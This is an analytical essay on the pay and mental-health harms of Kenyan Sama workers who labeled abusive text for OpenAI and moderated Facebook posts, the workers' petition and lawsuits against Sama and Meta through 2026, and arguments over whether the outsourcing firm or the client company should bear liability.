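Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74, so its range does not show what a typical labeler earned. Its lowest figure is below the receptionist's minimum wage. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because minimum wages are normally set before tax and the labelers' figures are after tax. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so the receptionist's rate is only a benchmark, and paying less than it does not prove that Sama broke the law.

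OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama replied that this rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. That is a fair reason not to treat the whole difference as profit, and Sama has not published the project's accounts. But the workers' pay was a small part of what OpenAI spent. If OpenAI had covered the full cost of doubling an agent's lowest take-home pay, its rate would have risen to about $13.80, before any extra taxes.

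The basic salary paid for the labeling itself, so whether workers were compensated for the harm depends mainly on the $70 bonus. Spread over 22 shifts a month, the bonus comes to between one and two cents per passage if workers labeled 150 to 250 passages a shift, as they reported, or about five cents if they labeled 70, as Sama reported. The bonus may have been a good deal for someone who felt no lasting effects, but it would hardly have covered treatment or lost earnings for someone who developed a serious illness. Workers also cannot judge whether a bonus is adequate unless they know the risk, and neither company has published an estimate of it.

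Several crowdworkers in the co-design sessions thought $30 to $50 an hour would be appropriate for this kind of work. One earned about $12.50 an hour for it, which is also the rate OpenAI paid Sama. Some task designers worried that higher pay would tempt people to ignore warnings and take on material they could not handle. The concern is reasonable, but low basic pay creates the same pressure by making a modest bonus hard to turn down. Shorter hours for the same pay would compensate people who read abuse without encouraging them to read more.

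Outsiders know the Nairobi figures only because Perrigo obtained internal documents. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers published with their AI model releases, and interviewed developers. They concluded that only developers can report authoritatively on the labor behind data and moderation. The developers they interviewed gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or meet a legal requirement.

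### The case for jobs at Sama

When Sama ended the project, the workers objected that it was how they provided for their families. Their objection is the best argument for the project, because they knew the work and the alternatives in Nairobi better than any outside critic.

Their answer fits the idea behind impact sourcing, which is outsourcing presented as a way to give jobs to people in poverty. Sama says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) partnered with the company to test part of this claim in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. They randomly divided 1,115 applicants to a ten-day Sama course into three groups. One received the training and a referral for a job at Sama, another received only the training, and a control group received neither.

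After about two and a half years, the group with training and a referral earned 37 percent more than the control group, and its unemployment rate was about 10 percentage points lower. Women's earnings rose by 60 percent and men's by 26 percent. About half of the referred group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably larger. Training alone produced no significant gain in earnings. Because referrals were assigned at random, these results are strong evidence that a job at Sama left people better off financially than their likely alternatives would have.

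The trial's results are not evidence that labeling abusive content benefited workers. The trial predates the OpenAI contracts, and the jobs it describes involved tasks such as tagging images. Participants with a referral reported greater life satisfaction, but the published results include no measure of trauma. A Sama employee who moved from labeling traffic signs to labeling sexual abuse already had the benefits of a formal job, so the move mainly added the bonus.

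Atkin and colleagues also call Sama's wage generous, at 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum. Perrigo's comparison uses a higher benchmark, the receptionist's minimum of $1.52 an hour, which comes to $301 a month over 22 nine-hour shifts. The average package in the trial was also worth $301 a month, including benefits, so it was well above the formal minimum and about equal to the minimum for a comparable office job.

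James Muldoon, Callum Cant, Mark Graham and Funda Ustek Spilda criticize this business model in *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023). They visited three Sama centers in Kenya and Uganda and followed up with online interviews. Workers described low wages, insecure contracts, tight discipline and gender-based harassment. The researchers argue that competition pushes an impact sourcing company to limit its social benefits to protect its margins, unless organized workers, civil society or regulators push back. Unlike the trial, their interviews cannot show what the same workers would have earned elsewhere, but the trial's income figures cannot show whether managers treated people well or whether workers received a fair share of what the client paid.

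A job can be better than the alternatives and still have unfair terms. Pidoux and colleagues write that data workers reject their working conditions, not the work itself. The labelers' protest at losing the project is consistent with this. Sama ended their exposure by taking away the work and the bonus. It could also have tried shorter reading periods, better support and a real option to refuse.

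## Who is legally responsible for the harm

Two groups of Sama workers, which news reports often treat as one, have made separate complaints. Workers who had labeled text for OpenAI took their complaint to Kenya's parliament in July 2023. Workers who had moderated Facebook posts sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company. The moderators' lawsuits do not name OpenAI. A ruling against Meta could still help the labelers, because both groups face the obstacle that their contracts were with Sama, not with the company that used their work.

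### The labelers' petition

The four petitioners said that their temporary contracts did not sufficiently describe the job, and that the project ended abruptly when they were already seriously ill. They asked the National Assembly's petitions committee to investigate Sama and other firms that do moderation and AI work for foreign technology companies, and to examine whether the labor ministry had protected the workers. Musau reported that they also called for the state to withdraw the licenses of companies that contribute to exploitation.

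They also demanded that parliament regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, protect outsourced workers under the Employment Act, and recognize exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. This recognition would probably help sick labelers most, because they would no longer have to persuade a court that reading such content can be dangerous.

The petitioners said they had no psychosocial support during the project, but labelers who had spoken to Perrigo earlier described counseling sessions that were rare and unhelpful. An inquiry would have to establish whether the petitioners meant they had no sessions or no useful ones.

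In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the work was "challenging" and said that people should do it "humanely and willingly". The company said it had its own ethical and wellness standards for such workers, but it did not respond to the claims about illness and missing support. Sama replied later, in *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* (Wangari, 2024), that it had left content moderation in March 2023, no longer worked with OpenAI and had not completed their "pilot project". These statements do not address a complaint about what happened in 2021 and 2022, when Sama delivered labels to OpenAI for months.

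Wangari's article appeared ten months after the petition and mentions no hearing, inquiry or decision in parliament. It is unclear whether the committee ever took up the petition. Musa Nyandusi, the labor ministry's secretary for occupational safety and health, told Wangari that the government had recognized some loopholes in its safety policy.

The petitioners were also involved in a new Content Moderators Union, which more than 150 people who worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT resolved to register in May 2023. A later court decision may make it easier to organize such workers. Omelo and Nyarianya reported in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court confirmed in June 2026 that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. The right to benefit from collective agreements is useful only where a union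 has already negotiated one.

### What the Facebook moderators claim

Sama began moderating Facebook posts in Nairobi in March 2019. It provided most of the platform's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). The posts were in many languages, so Sama recruited from across the continent. Many moderators needed a work permit to stay in Kenya, and some were refugees who could not safely go home.

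Daniel Motaung came from South Africa in 2019 to take one of these jobs. Sama fired him after he tried to form a union, saying he had bullied and coerced colleagues. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. He alleges forced labor and human trafficking, on the grounds that Sama recruited people abroad with misleading advertisements for jobs such as "call centre agents". He also alleges union busting and poor mental health support.

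The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* lists Motaung's demands, which include compensation for current and former Sama employees, the same pay scale and health care for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own staff, and an independent human rights audit of the Nairobi office. Sama denies the allegations.

The second case began when Sama told 260 Facebook moderators in January 2023 that their jobs would end. Forty-three of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the outsourcing firm that took over the work. The case had 183 petitioners by April 2023, and later reports put the number at 185 or 187. The petitioners call the redundancy a sham and say Meta and Sama were retaliating for Motaung's lawsuit. They also allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Foxglove's *Share your messages of support with the unfairly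 sacked content moderators* quotes a recruiter's message: "Unfortunately they will not accept candidates from Sama, it’s a strict no". Foxglove is a British nonprofit that supports the moderators, so the court will need to see the full exchange.

The companies gave different explanations for the layoffs. One moderator, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, testified that Sama managers told a staff meeting that Meta had refused to renew the contract. In its written notice, Sama said that it had itself decided not to renew the contract so that it could concentrate on computer vision. Meta said publicly that it respected Sama's decision. These differences are a good reason to question the decision-makers under oath, though they do not prove retaliation.

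### The rulings of 2023 and 2024

Meta has argued that Kenyan courts have no authority over it because it is not based in Kenya and does not trade there. It also says it never employed the moderators. In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri declined to remove Meta from Motaung's case. News outlets widely reported the ruling as a finding that Meta could be sued in Kenya.

The Employment and Labour Relations Court later described that decision more narrowly in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). Gakeri had not been satisfied that the court had jurisdiction over Meta, because Motaung had not sought permission to serve the court papers abroad. The judge let Motaung correct the omission instead of dropping Meta from the case. Gakeri granted the permission in January 2024, according to an overview of the cases by Toussaint Nothias of New York University.

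Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi rejected Meta's objections in the second case in April 2023. The alleged violations took place in Kenya, within the court's territory. The judge also held that workers can show that a company violated their rights without having a contract with it, if the company had control and authority over them. This principle could extend to other clients of outsourcing firms, including OpenAI. Nduma left the disputed facts, including whether Meta had such control, for trial.

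In June 2023, Kenyan judge Byram Ongaya called Facebook the "true employer" of its outsourced content moderators, according to Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). One reason, Nothias writes, was that they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. Ongaya halted the layoffs and ordered medical, psychiatric and psychological care for the moderators. *Kenyan Employment Court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* (Mc Laughlin, 2023) reports that the judge also told several ministries and public bodies to review the law on digital work. A month later, OpenAI's former labelers asked parliament for similar changes.

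The "true employer" finding in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) was provisional. The moderators had asked for orders "pending the hearing and determination of the petition". Judges make such orders to protect people until the trial, often on written evidence alone, and the trial can lead to a different conclusion. The published ruling carries a notice that another court later reviewed it.

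Meta and the moderators agreed in August 2023 to mediation by former Chief Justice Willy Mutunga, but the talks collapsed in October. DW's *Kenya* (2023) reports that the moderators rejected an offer as too low. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies had been stalling and refused to take responsibility. Both accounts may be true, since a company can offer a settlement without admitting fault.

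The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt because they had not been paid. Nduma refused in December 2023, finding that Meta had not deliberately defied the court. The ruling did not decide the moderators' claims against the company.

In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals, so both cases could proceed towards trial. The judges ruled only on whether Kenyan courts could hear the claims. The Associated Press's *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that the moderators were seeking $1.6 billion. That figure may be a mistake, because Nothias gives the same amount for a restitution fund in a separate lawsuit over hate speech on Facebook during Ethiopia's civil war.

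### What the court decided in 2026

Nduma was due to rule in both cases on February 12, 2026, but postponed the rulings without setting a new date. One petitioner, Naftali Andati Wambalo, told allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) that the delays were adding to the psychological harm.

In April, a summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) said that the court had "ruled in favour of 187 former Facebook content moderators". The summary mentions no compensation or other orders, and probably refers to a procedural ruling that Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) describes in more detail. In that ruling, the court summoned a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, for cross-examination, along with people who had given written evidence for Sama and the occupational safety authorities. It also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition and told both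 companies to answer it.

This was a gain for the moderators, who can now challenge Meta's evidence in person. O'Hanlon's affidavit states that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators call both statements misleading. The court awarded no damages and made no final finding that either company had broken the law. The parties were still waiting for a hearing date, and the reports mention no appeal.

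Another 30 former moderators have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, August 2026). One of the moderators, identified only as MAE, accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and firing people who did not obey. For comparison, Wangari puts Facebook's 2021 settlement of a California lawsuit over moderators' mental health at 6 billion shillings.

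### Control, benefit and ability to pay

One reason to hold a client responsible is that it controls the work. The moderators say that Meta wrote the rules, sent posts directly to their screens, set performance targets and tracked their time. Yilma testified that she had to process 500 to 1,000 items a day and was expected to average 60 seconds or less on each. If Meta set that pace, it could have reduced the exposure by slowing it, whoever the contracts named as the employer.

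Sama appears to have made other decisions, including those about shifts and counseling. Yilma developed insomnia, and in 2021 a psychiatrist linked it to her changing hours and recommended day shifts. She says she told Sama's management how night work affected her, but that little changed. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, another petitioner, testified that Sama's wellness counselors were not qualified psychologists or psychiatrists. On this evidence, each company controlled some of the conditions that may have made people ill, which is an argument for holding both responsible.

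OpenAI's control over its labelers is partly documented. OpenAI supplied the passages, and its researchers wrote the categories in its published rules, but it says that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for counseling. A court applying Nduma's principle would have to decide whether choosing what people read and what they must look for amounts to control and authority over them, a question no court has considered.

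A test based only on control could also discourage clients from protecting workers. A client that inspects counseling rooms and limits shifts creates evidence that it controls the workplace, so it could more easily deny responsibility if it did neither. To avoid this, a court could also consider what control the client could have exercised, such as setting a limit on daily exposure in the contract.

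It is easier to show that the clients benefited from the work. Meta needed moderators to keep Facebook usable, and OpenAI used the Nairobi labels for its filters. When the labelers filed their petition, Martha Dark, Foxglove's director, said that ChatGPT's success depended on hidden and underpaid workers. But advertisers and users also benefit from moderation, and nobody proposes that they should pay for a moderator's treatment. Benefiting from the work is therefore a better reason to make a client contribute to the cost of the harm than to find that the client caused it.

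Motaung's lawyers argued that the court had jurisdiction over Meta partly because the company offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them. A similar argument against OpenAI would be weaker for the period of the labeling, which ended months before the company released ChatGPT.

A defendant's ability to pay determines whether workers who win a judgment can collect it. It isn't evidence of fault, and if it were the only test, any rich company would be liable for a poorer one's mistakes. The OpenAI contracts were worth about $150,000 to Sama. Even if Sama had kept all of that to compensate three dozen labelers, each would have received only about $4,200.

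Sama's position has since weakened. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the work. According to *Kenyan outsourcing company for Meta sacks workers* (2026), Meta said it was ending the relationship because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it paid living wages and provided medical benefits and on-site counseling.

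The loss of the contract shows how much an outsourcing firm can depend on its client, although the power to end a contract is different from daily control of the work. It also makes the choice of defendant more important, because workers with a judgment against Sama alone might recover little or nothing if Sama closed before the trials ended. In November 2026, the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organization, argued that outsourcing leaves workers chasing a contractor, and called for compensation and tighter regulation (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

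Joint and several liability would address this problem. Under that rule, workers can collect the full amount from either company, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. Ongaya applied it to the moderators' legal costs in 2023. A court could extend the rule to damages if it found both companies responsible, so the workers would still have to prove Meta's part in the harm.

### The case for making the outsourcing firm liable

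A Kenyan bill would do the opposite and place liability on the outsourcing firm. The main political argument for protecting clients is employment. Wangari reports that the government is counting on digital work to create a million jobs, and foreign companies may send contracts elsewhere if they risk being sued by people they did not hire. The opinion article *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the desire for these jobs has effectively put the government on Meta's side. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama raised its legal trouble with Kenya's president.

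The bill's approach also has legal arguments in its favor. The outsourcing firm hires the workers, sees them every day and can notice when someone is ill. It is also present in Kenya, so a worker with a claim against it would avoid the kind of dispute that moderators spent years on to establish that they could sue Meta there. The employment argument also has some support from the randomized trial of Sama's job program, in which access to these jobs raised people's incomes considerably.

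It is less certain that client liability drives work away. The moderators themselves allege that Meta and Sama closed the Facebook operation because Motaung had sued. If they are right, the industry's warning is accurate. But the remedy would be to penalize retaliation, since otherwise any company could escape labor law by threatening to leave. Meta's stated reason for dropping Sama in 2026 was the firm's standards, not the lawsuits.

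Meta also ended a moderation contract with Telus, a Canadian outsourcing firm, which cited the loss when it cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona in 2025. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union has sued both companies to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. The larger unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

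Kenyan law could make the outsourcing firm liable first and require the client to pay whatever the firm cannot. Workers would keep the advantages of a local defendant without depending on that firm's finances. Clients would have a reason to check a firm's counseling, workloads and insurance before signing, and to pay enough to cover them.
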